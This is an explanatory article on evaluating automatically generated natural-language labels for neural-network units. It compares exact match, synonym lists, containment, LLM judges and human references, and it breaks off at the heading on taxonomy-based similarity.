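# Scoring free-text concept labels against reference descriptions: embedding similarity, language-model judges and human raters

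## What a free-text label is and how it gets scored

A free-text label is a short description, in ordinary language, of what one internal part of a neural network responds to. A network has many thousands of these parts, and each takes on a number for every input. Some of these numbers track things that people have words for. For example, one part of an image classifier may have high values for pictures of table lamps and low values for nearly everything else, while a part of a language model may have high values for legal clauses. Researchers use labels to check whether a network relies on features it should not, and sometimes to find parts they want to remove. Large networks have too many parts for people to describe by hand, so software writes the labels, and it often gets them wrong. One way to check a label is to measure how close it is to a description that there is reason to trust.

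### Units and exemplar sets

A part of a network that receives a label is usually called a *unit*. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as a part of a network that can have its own meaning. The simplest example is a single neuron or, in an image network, a single convolutional channel (a filter that slides across the picture and returns a map of where its pattern occurs). The paper covers only units that return one number per input, which excludes attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another in a language model. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of labelling methods for language models, also covers attention heads.

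Single neurons are often awkward to label. A layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, in which case it is *polysemantic*. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) shows a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes. The common remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. Its encoder turns the layer's activation vector $h$ into a much longer vector $z$ in which most entries are zero, and its decoder rebuilds $h$ from $z$:

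$$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

Each entry of $z$ is one SAE feature, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is that feature's direction in the layer's activation space. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept.

Most labellers (the methods that write the labels) work from a unit's *exemplar set*, the inputs that activate it most strongly. Formally, for unit $i$ with activation $f_i(x)$ on input $x$, the set is

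$$E_i = \{x : f_i(x) > \eta_i\}$$

for some threshold $\eta_i$. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* it holds 15 images, each with a mask over the regions where the activation passes the unit's 99th percentile. An exemplar set shows only the top of a unit's range. Feldhus and Kopf point out that a feature may represent different concepts at different strengths of activation, and whatever it does at medium strength leaves no trace in the set.

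### From a fixed list to open text

Early automatic labellers chose from a closed list. For *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled Broden, a collection of images labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, with more than a thousand objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. For each unit, their method keeps the top 0.5% of activations, which gives a mask over every image. It then compares this mask with each concept's mask by intersection over union, which is the area that both cover divided by the area that either covers, with both areas summed over the data set. The concept with the highest value becomes the label if that value exceeds 0.04.

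Such a method can only return concepts on its list. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit matching an understandable concept will score badly if Broden does not contain that concept. The label it returns may also differ from the one a person would choose. For example, Network Dissection returned "crosswalk" for a unit that a human annotator had described as "horizontal lines".

Free-text labels can describe concepts that a fixed list leaves out. One neuron in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* responds to splashes of water, which had no clear equivalent in earlier vocabularies, and Feldhus and Kopf describe the same move away from fixed concepts in work on language models. Free-text labels are also harder to score. When the label and reference come from the same list, the label is correct if it matches the reference. But two people describing the same unit in their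 own words will seldom write the same string, so a person or program has to decide whether two different strings mean the same thing.

### How labellers produce a label

MILAN, the method of the 2022 paper, treats labelling as a search for the description $d$ that says most about the exemplar set $E$. It scores each candidate by weighted pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{wpmi}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

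The first term is the probability that a person who saw these image regions would write $d$. MILAN estimates it with an image-captioning model trained on MILANNOTATIONS, a collection of human descriptions of exemplar sets. The second term is the probability that a person would write $d$ about any unit. MILAN estimates this with a small language model trained on the same descriptions. Subtracting the second term penalises stock phrases. Suppose, for illustration, that "objects" has probability 0.10 given the exemplars and 0.05 in general, while "road vehicles" has 0.08 and 0.001. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the value MILAN uses, and natural logarithms, "objects" gets −1.70 and "road vehicles" gets −1.14, so the more specific phrase scores higher even though the captioning model gave it a slightly lower probability. A full weight of $\lambda = 1$ tends to produce clumsy text, because it also penalises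 common words such as "the". MILAN takes 50 candidates that the captioning model rates as probable, re-ranks them by the formula and returns the best. The result can still be vague. For a unit that a person had described as "sea life", MILAN returned "similar color patterns".

CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) requires no training and no human descriptions of units. It is built on CLIP, a model whose separate image and text encoders produce similar vectors for a picture and its caption.

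1. For $N$ images and $M$ candidate concepts, CLIP computes a table $P$ of scores, in which $P_{i,j}$ is the inner product of the vector for image $i$ and the vector for concept $j$. Each concept thus has a column of $N$ scores.
2. The network under study processes the same images, and the method records the unit's average activation on each. That gives the unit a column of $N$ numbers too.
3. The label is the concept whose column best matches the unit's column.

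The chosen label depends on how "best matches" is defined. Plain cosine similarity between the two columns performed poorly, which Oikarinen and Weng suspect is because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the unit. They settled on a softened version of the mutual-information score, in which an image counts in proportion to the probability that it belongs to the exemplar set. The default candidates are the 20,000 most common English words. Swapping in another list is much easier than marking up pixels, but the method can still only choose labels from the list it is given.

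Labellers that use a large language model (LLM) have no list. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* described how GPT-4 wrote explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model. GPT-4's explanations were then worse than those people wrote. The basic method has changed little since. Researchers collect the top-activating examples, show them to an LLM and ask what they have in common. Other researchers applied this method to SAE features, also in 2023, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) scaled it up to millions of them. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses up to five examples per feature and a single call, in which the LLM completes the sentence "this neuron activates for ...". *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 the names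 and categories of 25 shop items and lets it answer that there is no clear concept.

The wording of the prompt affects the label. The multimodal pipeline's prompt includes an instruction to be specific, while the recommender pipeline's prompt calls for a broad theme such as "Women's shoes". Given the same unit, the two prompts could well produce labels of different breadth, and neither label would be a mistake under its own prompt.

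Some recent labellers test candidate labels as they generate them. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) starts from a scoreboard of concepts with the unit's average activation for each. An LLM reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the concept joins the scoreboard with the unit's mean activation on those pictures. After ten rounds, the LLM also proposes a summary of the three best concepts, which is tested the same way, and the highest-scoring concept becomes the label. In one case, the starting vocabulary gave "pool table", the LLM then proposed "weightlifting", which activated the unit more strongly, and the summary step produced "physical exercise". On average, a quarter of the concepts that LINE found were missing from the predefined vocabulary.

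Other work from 2026 drops the examples altogether and turns an internal direction straight into words. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, take the decoder direction of an SAE feature and add it to an LLM's own internal representations while the LLM processes a fixed prompt that ends in "The target concept is:". At each of the last few positions of the prompt, the representation $h$ becomes

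$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\hat{v}$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the direction scaled to length one, $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the representations at those positions, and $\alpha$ (0.2 by default) sets the strength. The layers above the injection point, which Meng and colleagues fine-tune for the purpose, then generate the label. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a similar method, which also injects a feature into an LLM but trains the LLM by preference optimisation, that is, by rewarding the better of several explanations. SAEVerbalizer's independence from examples has a limit, since its training data are labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of units, and an LLM had inferred those labels from top-activating text. Its output can differ from the catalogue all the same. Where Neuronpedia had "lasting, enduring, eternal states", SAEVerbalizer wrote "forever", and the word that activated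 the feature most was indeed "forever" each time.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe in words the whole state of a layer at one point in a text, rather than a unit. They train one LLM to describe the state and another to rebuild the state from the description, so the description has to carry information about the state. It can still include invented details, such as a king's name when the input mentions only his dynasty.

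### The scoring problem

A reference-based score is a function $s(\ell, r)$ that takes a label $\ell$ and a reference $r$, both strings, and returns either a number or a yes/no answer. It does not take the network or the inputs that activate the unit, so information about them can reach the score only through $r$.

A behaviour-based score measures how well the label predicts what the unit does. It requires the network, a set of test inputs and the label, but no reference. In the framework of Oikarinen and colleagues, nearly all such scores compare two lists of numbers: the unit's activation on each test input, and the degree to which the labelled concept is present in that input. Behaviour-based and reference-based scores can differ for the same label. *SAEExplainer* reports an SAE feature that Neuronpedia describes broadly as web development instructions. Texts generated from that description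 did not activate the feature, while texts generated from a label about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. The Dart label would therefore get the higher behaviour-based score. A reference-based score that used the Neuronpedia text as its reference would give the Dart label less than the maximum because it departs from that text. Oikarinen and colleagues distrust reference-based scoring for a related reason. It assumes that each unit has a single correct description that somebody can find, and they doubt that this is true of many real units.

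Reference-based scoring has two advantages: it takes few resources, and some units have a dependable reference. In the final layer of an image classifier, for example, each unit corresponds to a named class, and Oikarinen and Weng used those names to test CLIP-Dissect.

The score $s$ can come from a text-similarity program, which turns the label and the reference into vectors and measures how close they are. It can also come from an LLM judge, a language model given both texts and instructions for deciding whether they match. A person can also read both texts and decide, but this is slower and more expensive.

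Suppose a unit in an image classifier activates on cars, lorries, buses and motorcycles, and its reference description is "road transport". Five labellers each give the unit a different label, and a scorer has to compare each label with the reference.

| Label | Relation to "road transport" |
|---|---|
| "ground vehicles" | Near-synonym: almost the same things in other words (though trains are ground vehicles too) |
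| "transport" | Broader: includes road transport along with ships, trains and aircraft |
| "buses" | Narrower: one kind of road transport |
| "air transport" | Near miss: another kind of transport, close in meaning and wrong |
| "traffic jams" | Associated: something that happens on roads, neither a kind of road transport nor a category that contains it |

Few people would object to the label "ground vehicles", but "air transport" is wrong. A scorer that only counted shared words would still rank "air transport" above "ground vehicles", the best label, because only "air transport" shares a word with the reference.

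The ranking of the other three labels is debatable. "Transport" would lead a reader to expect the unit to activate on aircraft, which it does not, while "buses" correctly predicts activation on buses but leaves out cars. Which error is worse depends on what the reader wants the label for. The error may also be outside the labeller's control. A method that picks single words from a list cannot return "road transport", so "transport" or "buses" may be the best it can do. "Traffic jams" could come from an exemplar set in which most pictures happened to show crowded motorways.

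Any scoring method determines how much credit each of these relations gets, even if its designers didn't consider the question. Meng and colleagues deliberately chose a generous rule. They instruct their LLM judge to answer yes if the label and reference are synonyms, overlap strongly, are subset and superset, or have a strong direct association, and to answer no only if they are "meaningfully unrelated". Under that wording, "ground vehicles", "transport", "buses" and probably "traffic jams" all pass. The one plainly wrong label might pass too, since road transport and air transport are related.

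## Where reference descriptions come from and what makes one correct

A high reference-based score means that a label is close to its reference. Whether the label also describes the unit correctly depends on who or what wrote the reference and what evidence they had. Researchers take references from the class names of a classifier's output units, concepts they have planted in a unit themselves, captions by crowd workers, descriptions by language models, and published findings by experts. Class names and planted concepts exist before anyone looks at the unit's activations, but the other three are attempts to work out what a unit does and can be wrong.

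### Class names and planted concepts

Training pushes each output unit of an image classifier towards a high value when the picture belongs to its class, so the class name provides a reference that nobody has to infer. If a labeller returns "goldfish" for the goldfish unit, it has recovered a concept the unit was trained to detect. Designers of concept bottleneck models also train each unit in a hidden layer to track a named concept, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and these names can serve as references too.

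Even a class name describes what the unit was trained to detect, which isn't exactly how it behaves. Classifiers make mistakes, so the goldfish unit will have a high value for some pictures without goldfish. A label that mentioned those pictures would be more accurate than the class name but would score lower.

Researchers can plant a concept by building a unit that responds to something they have chosen, as the FIND benchmark does with synthetic functions. Oikarinen and colleagues simulated neurons whose value is 1 when a concept is present and 0 otherwise, so that concept is the correct description by construction. A labeller whose description matches the planted concept has shown that it can find the right answer when there is exactly one.

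Known concepts can also be used to test the scoring methods. Oikarinen and colleagues took units with known concepts from several vision and language models and paired each unit with its correct concept and with many wrong ones. They then measured how well behaviour-based scores ranked the correct pairs above the wrong ones, on a scale where 1 means that every correct pair outscored every wrong one. The correlation between a unit's activations and the presence of the concept did best, averaging 0.88. Recall, which uses only the inputs that activate the unit most, averaged 0.67. This test would be hard to interpret with inferred references, because a poor result could mean that the reference was wrong.

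### Captions by crowd workers

MILANNOTATIONS, the collection of captions used to train the MILAN labeller, covers about 20,000 units in seven vision models. Four of the models classify images, two generate them, and one learned from images without labels. For each unit, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, captioned an exemplar set of 15 images with the active regions highlighted, producing about 60,000 captions in total.

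The instruction in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* began: "In one sentence, summarize everything shown inside the highlighted regions in the images." The researchers told workers that the regions might all show the same thing or several different things, and asked them not to mention the highlighting. Workers needed at least 100 approved tasks on the site and an approval rate of at least 95%. They also had to pass a short test that involved choosing the most descriptive caption for two hand-picked units from another network. They had up to an hour per unit but took about 30 seconds, and earned $0.08 per unit, which at that pace is $9.60 an hour.

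Workers can name an obvious object in half a minute, but some units need more thought. For one unit in the classifier AlexNet, three workers wrote "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". The first listed things in the pictures, while the other two described a shape. The label "whiskers" would score well against the first caption and badly against the others. Workers often differed in this way, and measured agreement between them was low.

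Agreement with a crowd caption shows that the labeller described these 15 pictures much as a lay person would. It does not test whether the label fits other pictures, because the worker saw only these 15. MILAN's captioning model learned from MILANNOTATIONS, so its scores on held-out units also partly reflect how well it picked up the workers' way of describing things. The 2022 paper calls this evaluation a sanity check on the learned models, not direct evidence that MILAN is a reliable interpretability tool.

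### Descriptions by language models

Descriptions like those on Neuronpedia are cheaper to produce, so there are far more of them. Like the crowd captions, they depend on the exemplar set, and they can also be poor. Meng and colleagues manually checked 200 randomly chosen SAE features from one layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B. For 155, the top-activating passages had no coherent pattern that a short description could capture. Of the other 45, Neuronpedia's description was accurate for 23 (11.5% of the full sample) and inaccurate for 22.

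Meng and colleagues therefore filtered the descriptions before using them. An LLM read each description with up to 12 passages, marked to show where the feature was most active. It rated how consistent the active words were and how specific the description was, each from 1 to 5, and judged whether the description fitted each passage. Descriptions that passed went through a stricter round with up to eight passages. For the most demanding test sets, a description needed a 5 on both scales and had to fit at least seven of eight passages. Meng and colleagues then inspected 50 of the surviving pairs and found them generally sound.

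Filtering improves the references, but a score computed on those that remain covers only features with a clear pattern, which were a minority in the hand-checked sample. The filter also relies on top-activating passages, the same kind of evidence used to produce the descriptions. Meng and colleagues treat agreement with a reference as a proxy for quality and acknowledge that agreement does not show that a label is correct.

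Sometimes the label is better than the reference. In the "forever" case, Neuronpedia's text would lead a reader to expect words such as "permanent" as well. Meng and colleagues list several similar cases.

| What activated the feature most | Reference from Neuronpedia | Label from SAEVerbalizer |
|---|---|---|
| "forever" | "lasting, enduring, eternal states" | "forever" |
| "sometimes" | "introduces contingencies" | "sometimes" |
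| "nasty" | "describing bad or unpleasant things" | "nasty" |
| "mere" before a noun phrase | "just a basic descriptor" | "mere followed by a qualifier" |
| "utmost" before various nouns | "utmost care, respect, or seriousness" | "utmost importance" |

The label for "utmost" is arguably no better than the reference, since what the passages share is the word itself. Meng and colleagues also selected these cases, so the list does not show how often a label beats its reference. When it does, though, a reference-based score cannot register the improvement. A copy of the reference gets the maximum on any sensible scale, so

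$$s(r, r) \geq s(\ell, r)$$

for every label $\ell$. A generous judge might give "forever" full marks, and a strict one would mark it down. Neither would place it above the vaguer text it improves on.

### The argument that many units have no single correct description

Oikarinen and colleagues object to comparing labels with references at all, so better annotators would not resolve their objection. Their argument is roughly as follows.

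1. Closeness to a reference shows that a label is correct only if the reference is correct and labels with a different meaning are not.
2. Each unit must therefore have one correct description, apart from differences in wording.
3. There must also be some way of finding that description.
4. Many real units have no such description, because they are polysemantic or because they respond to something without a name, such as a specific graphical pattern.
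5. For these units, it is better to measure how well the label matches the unit's activations.

Polysemantic units support step 4 less than they seem to. Oikarinen and colleagues mention a common model in which such a unit activates for any of several concepts, and they count "water OR river" as a concept. By that standard, "dog faces and cupcakes" is a single correct description of the neuron that responds to both, but it can be hard to find. If a worker notices only the dogs and the labeller returns "cupcakes", the label will score close to zero even though each has half the answer. Several references per unit would help. Feldhus and Kopf describe work by Kopf and colleagues (2025) in which annotators gave polysemantic neurons more than one concept.

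Patterns without a name are a harder case because people can only approximate them, and two good approximations can be worded very differently. The worker who wrote of lines radiating from a nucleus may have been approximating such a pattern.

Even a unit with one nameable concept may have more than one correct description, because an annotator can describe the inputs that activate it or its effect on the network's output. A true label about outputs could therefore score badly against a true reference about inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues think an ideal explanation would cover both, possibly with a different description for each. The description can also depend on the data used. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021), which Oikarinen and colleagues cite, found that neurons in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning when judged by the examples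 that activated them most in one data set, and a completely different meaning in another. Two annotators with different data could contradict each other even if each faithfully described what they saw.

Reference-based scoring works for output units and planted units because their concepts are known. But people mostly want labels for hidden units, and it is not clear how much a result on output units shows about those. The evidence from Oikarinen and colleagues' experiments is mixed. In one pair of tests, they removed half of the marks that record where a concept is present, or added as many false marks as there were true ones, and checked whether a behaviour-based score fell. The results for simulated units closely matched those for real units in both hidden and output layers. Oikarinen and colleagues also give a general explanation for the failures, which is that the failing scores mostly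 work poorly for rare concepts. They are confident that this finding holds widely, but more cautious about their ranking of scores on units with known concepts, because output units may differ systematically from hidden ones.

A labeller's success on output units calls for the same caution, because these units are an easy case. Training gives each one a single concept with a name. Failure is probably more informative than success about how a labeller will do on other units. If it cannot find "goldfish" for the goldfish unit, there is little reason to trust it on units whose concept nobody knows. This fits how several studies use similarity to a reference, which Feldhus and Kopf describe as a sanity check or a test on features with known correlates. For broader comparisons, they propose a benchmark of network components with "gold" descriptions, which experts would first have to agree on.

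### Published findings by experts

Research on circuits looks like a good source of reference descriptions. A circuit is a set of attention heads and other components that together carry out one task. Unlike crowd workers, the experts who describe a circuit run experiments on its components. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested whether an automated system could reproduce the descriptions in six published analyses.

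| Task | What the model has to do | Model | Units in the circuit | Published roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | Complete "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | GPT-2 Small | 18 | 6 |
| IOI | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 |
| Greater-than | Predict an end year later than the start year | GPT-2 Small | 12 | 2 |
| Acronyms | Predict the last letter of a three-letter acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 | 3 |
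| Coloured objects | Give the colour of an object mentioned earlier | GPT-2 Medium | 27 | 3 |
| Entity tracking | Name the object in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 | 4 |

In the system, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 studied one unit at a time. It could look up which words a head attends to, translate a unit's output into the words it makes more likely, and replace that output with its value from another prompt to see how the prediction changed. The agent worked in rounds, reading the latest results, proposing a few hypotheses and choosing new experiments, until it was ready to write a short description. This took 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls on average. Claude then grouped the units with similar descriptions. For comparison, Haklay and colleagues built a one-shot system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and wrote its description straight away.

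GPT-5 acted as the judge and matched each description to one of the roles published for that circuit. Haklay and colleagues also compared the groupings with the experts' groupings without using a judge. Both systems came fairly close to the experts but did not match them consistently, and the agent did about as well as the one-shot system. The matching was a lenient test, because with two to seven roles to choose from, a random match would be right 14% to 50% of the time, and a description with wrong details could still be matched correctly if it resembled the right role more than the others.

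In some of the disagreements, the reference description turned out to be questionable. Tigges and colleagues (2024) had described head 6 of layer 2 in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token (a word or part of a word) just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then ran the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of text, and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

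That figure does not clearly refute the published description. In a long passage, 42% is far above chance, and Tigges and colleagues were describing the head's role in one task. Whether the head deserves the name depends on how regularly it must show the behaviour, and on which text. Comparing the label with the reference cannot settle either point.

The entity-tracking circuit has a similar problem on a larger scale. Prakash and colleagues (2024) had assigned 40 of its heads to one role, fetching the object in the box that the prompt asks about. Haklay and colleagues ran these heads on 500 examples. One head attended most strongly to the correct object in 90% of the examples, another in 2%, and 28 of the 40 in fewer than half. One head's output, translated into words, pointed most strongly to a wrong object in 66% of the examples. The published description may well be true of the group as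 a whole, but the evaluation used it as the reference for every head in the group. Conversely, one head in this circuit appears under three of the four published roles, so it has three references.

Haklay and colleagues also criticise the comparison for ignoring how a system reached its answer. The agent tested its hypotheses on its own prompts, for example with companies in place of people. The one-shot system could not do this, and the scoring did not take it into account. Leaving it out seems right when judging a single description. Testing matters more when choosing a labeller for a circuit without a published answer, because a system that tests its guesses has a chance to discard the wrong ones.

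### Memorised references

A published reference may also be part of the labeller's training data. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results or web access. Claude named the published roles and the heads that fill them, by layer and number. Its list of "name movers", the heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence, was exactly correct. GPT-5, the judge, also reproduced parts of the circuit, though with errors.

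The ordinary results gave little sign of this. Claude did not mention recognising the task, and most of the descriptions avoided the published terms, though one from the one-shot system used "name mover". Both systems also made mistakes, even though the model behind them could have reproduced the right answers. Guessing is a related problem. When asked about the entity-tracking circuit, Claude said it had no specific knowledge of it, then sketched an account broadly like the published one. Researchers have described only a few circuits in this much detail, and their roles are well known, so a model trained on the literature can often guess what an expert would say.

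To find out whether Claude was using the experimental evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted it. They replaced each result with a mixture

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot \text{original} + \alpha \cdot \text{shuffled}$$

in which the shuffled version contains the same numbers in random places. They ran both systems on the IOI task at seven noise levels, from $\alpha = 0$ (no noise) to $\alpha = 1$ (nothing but noise), and repeated each run three times. Accuracy fell substantially once $\alpha$ passed 0.7. Had Claude simply recited the literature, the noise should have made little difference.

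Accuracy hardly changed at lower noise levels, which could be due to memory or to a pattern that remained visible through the noise. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the right name in every prompt. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the right name keeps at least 0.32. The shuffled part adds 0.48 to some other token, but to a different one in each prompt if the shuffling is independent, so the right name would still stand out over ten prompts. The experiment is therefore good evidence against pure recitation, but it doesn't show whether memory helps Claude recognise a role once there is some evidence for it.

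Haklay and colleagues recommend that comparisons with published work account explicitly for memorisation and guessing. The same caution seems sensible for other public references, since an LLM labeller's training data may have included Neuronpedia's descriptions or the MILANNOTATIONS captions. Concepts that researchers newly choose and plant for each test do not have this problem.

### Testing groups of units without a reference

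Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no expert descriptions. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping them should make little difference to the model. A head's weights have two parts: the KQ part determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV part determines what information it passes on. Haklay and colleagues swap each part separately between two heads and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

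$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if the swap leaves the probabilities unchanged and grows as they move apart.

A good grouping puts heads close to the others in their group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. If $a$ is a head's average distance to the others in its group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group, the head's score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. The grouping's score is the average over all heads.

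Haklay and colleagues report results for every task except greater-than. Random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, the two automated systems' groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. Neither system's average exceeded the experts' score on any task. Results varied a good deal from run to run, and Haklay and colleagues suggest using the measure to pick the most coherent run. Groupings with higher scores also tended to agree more with the experts' groupings on four tasks, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.74, but the correlation was only 0.03 for IOI in Pythia-160M.

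This support is partly circular, because it relies on expert groupings that Haklay and colleagues question in the same paper. They present the measure as a proof of concept that does not solve all the problems they found. The measure applies only to attention heads, and it evaluates how a system groups them, not how it describes them, so a group made up of all the name movers would get the same score if it were labeled "punctuation heads".

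## Exact matches, synonyms and word taxonomies

The simplest reference-based score checks whether the label and the reference are the same string. This is *exact match*:

$$s_{exact}(\ell, r) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \ell = r \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Exact match takes almost no computation and is reproducible, but it gives no credit to a correct label that is worded differently from the reference. *Synonyms* are words with the same meaning, like "sofa" and "couch". *Paraphrases* are longer expressions with the same meaning, like "lines radiating from a centre" and "a star-shaped pattern of lines". Exact match scores both pairs zero, the same score it gives unrelated words like "sofa" and "goldfish".

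### When exact match is fair

Exact match is a fair test only if the labeller could have produced the reference string. Oikarinen and Weng therefore used it only where the labeller chose from a list that included the right answer. One of their tests used the output units of a classifier trained on Places365, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of place. CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection both chose labels from the concepts in Broden, which include the names of 267 of the 365 classes. On those 267 units, CLIP-Dissect returned the exact class name for 155 (58.05%) and Network Dissection for 117 (43.82%).

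Neither method could have named the other 98 units correctly. Including them would have capped accuracy at 73% and lowered the two results to 42% and 32%. Oikarinen and Weng consider the test favourable to Network Dissection, because Places365 overlaps heavily with Broden. They left out MILAN because it generates its own text. If MILAN had described the attic unit as "rooms with sloping ceilings", exact match would have counted that as a failure.

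In another test, the candidates were the 1,000 class names of ImageNet, a large image collection, and the units were the 1,000 outputs of a classifier trained on it. CLIP-Dissect named 95% of the units correctly when it used ImageNet pictures, but only 46.2% when it used pictures from CIFAR-100, a different collection. CLIP-Dissect can therefore pick the right name out of 1,000 when it has suitable pictures, but the test didn't measure whether a labeller without the list would produce a name as specific as "Dandie Dinmont", a breed of terrier.

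### Word forms, synonym lists and containment

The smallest change to exact matching is to normalise both strings before comparing them. Network Dissection's labels include "attic-s", where the "-s" seems to mark a scene, and this does not match "attic" until a program removes the ending. Programs can also convert text to lower case, make plurals singular and unify spellings such as "grey" and "gray".

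Normalising sometimes merges different concepts. In Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*, "Cardigan" is a name for class 264, a dog breed, and differs only in its capital letter from "cardigan", class 474, a garment. ImageNet also has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", because a sunglass was originally a lens for starting fires with the sun's rays. Merging these two does no harm in practice. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* that the annotators had not kept the distinction and that both classes contain the same kind of picture.

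Normalising doesn't match "sofa" to "couch", so the scorer also needs a list of acceptable answers for each reference. ImageNet supplies many such lists because its classes come from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words into sets of synonyms called *synsets*. For example, "trash can", "garbage can" and "dustbin" are all correct labels for class 412. However, some names appear on two lists. "Panda" is listed for both the red panda and the giant panda, and "polecat" for both the polecat and the skunk. The label "panda" would therefore get full marks on the red panda unit, although most readers would picture a giant panda.

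Kisel and colleagues extended the lists with a set $E$ of pairs of classes that they treat as interchangeable. If $R$ is the set of correct classes, the set of accepted classes is

$$R^* = R \cup \{b : a \in R \text{ and } \{a,b\} \in E\}$$

Some of these pairs are true synonyms, such as "notebook computer" and "laptop", but others are not, such as bookshop and library, printer and photocopier, and seashore and lakeshore. Kisel and colleagues accept them because a photograph often does not show which of the two it is. That is reasonable when grading an answer about one picture, but more debatable for a unit's label, since a unit that activates on both bookshops and libraries responds to more than a reader would expect from the label "library".

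Another repair is *text containment* (also called text inclusion), which accepts a label if the reference appears anywhere inside it. This helps with wordy labels such as "the object in the image is a sofa". Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, point out that it can be too strict or too lenient. The label "Labrador" fails when the reference is "labrador dog", because the label is the shorter string, while "trash can" passes when the reference is "can". If the program compares letters instead of whole words, "elephant" also passes for "ant". Whole-word matching prevents that, but "tiger shark" still passes for "tiger". Containment also rewards long labels, because a list of fifty animals passes for any animal on the list.

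### How much the choice matters at scale

Researchers who test vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in text, have to grade many free-text answers against class names. Conti and colleagues showed 13 of these models the pictures in ten data sets and asked "What type of object is in this image?" without offering any options. They scored each answer by containment, by two embedding similarities, and by asking a small LLM, Llama 3.2 3B, whether the answer fitted the class name. The table shows the percentage of answers accepted for two of the models.

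| Data sets | Qwen2VL 7B: containment | Qwen2VL 7B: LLM judge | LLaVA-OV 7B: containment | LLaVA-OV 7B: LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects and places | 46.4 | 78.7 | 30.8 | 53.2 |
| Textures, actions, satellite images | 10.3 | 42.6 | 7.2 | 28.1 |
| Flowers, food, pets | 34.6 | 64.0 | 6.4 | 40.4 |
| Car and aircraft models | 0.8 | 63.0 | 0.0 | 76.7 |

Synonyms that containment missed probably explain part of the gap on common objects. They cannot explain much of the gap in the last row, because there are few other names for a car of a given make, model and year. More likely, the models often answered "car" or "aircraft" and the judge accepted it. LLaVA-OV 7B had the highest judge score of the 13 models on these data sets and the lowest score on one of the embedding measures, which fits that explanation. Containment therefore gives too little credit here, and the judge gives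 credit for answers that many users would find too vague.

The choice of score also changed which systems looked best. A simple baseline, which used CLIP to find the closest caption in a database, beat nine of the 13 models on containment, but the judge consistently rated the models above the baseline. *Fine-R1* (2026), a study of fine-grained recognition, still used containment, and seven general-purpose models averaged between 8% and 14% on it. Those figures alone don't distinguish rejected answers that were wrong from those that were vague or differently worded.

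Kisel and colleagues found that models given a list of labels sometimes answer with a string that is not on it. They tested models on 31,250 ImageNet pictures whose labels they had corrected. They gave four of the models all 1,000 class names in the prompt and told them to choose one. InternVL3.5 answered outside the list for 0.9% of the pictures and LLaVA-OneVision for 26.8%. Depending on the model, 22% to 36% of the answers outside the list were part of a class name.

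Earlier researchers had counted answers that matched no class name as wrong. Kisel and colleagues replaced each one with the class name whose text embedding was closest, which raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 52.8% to 62.8%. Excluding pictures for which they counted any answer as correct, 21% to 40% of the replacements were right, depending on the model. Some of the others were wrong because the model had misidentified the object.

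With the same method, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen3-VL did better when they answered freely than when they chose from the list. An earlier study that used containment had found that free answers were always worse. Kisel and colleagues attribute that finding to string matching, but they also tested newer models, which may account for some of the difference. Their method is hard to apply to hidden units because it needs a complete list of possible right answers.

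### Similarity in a taxonomy

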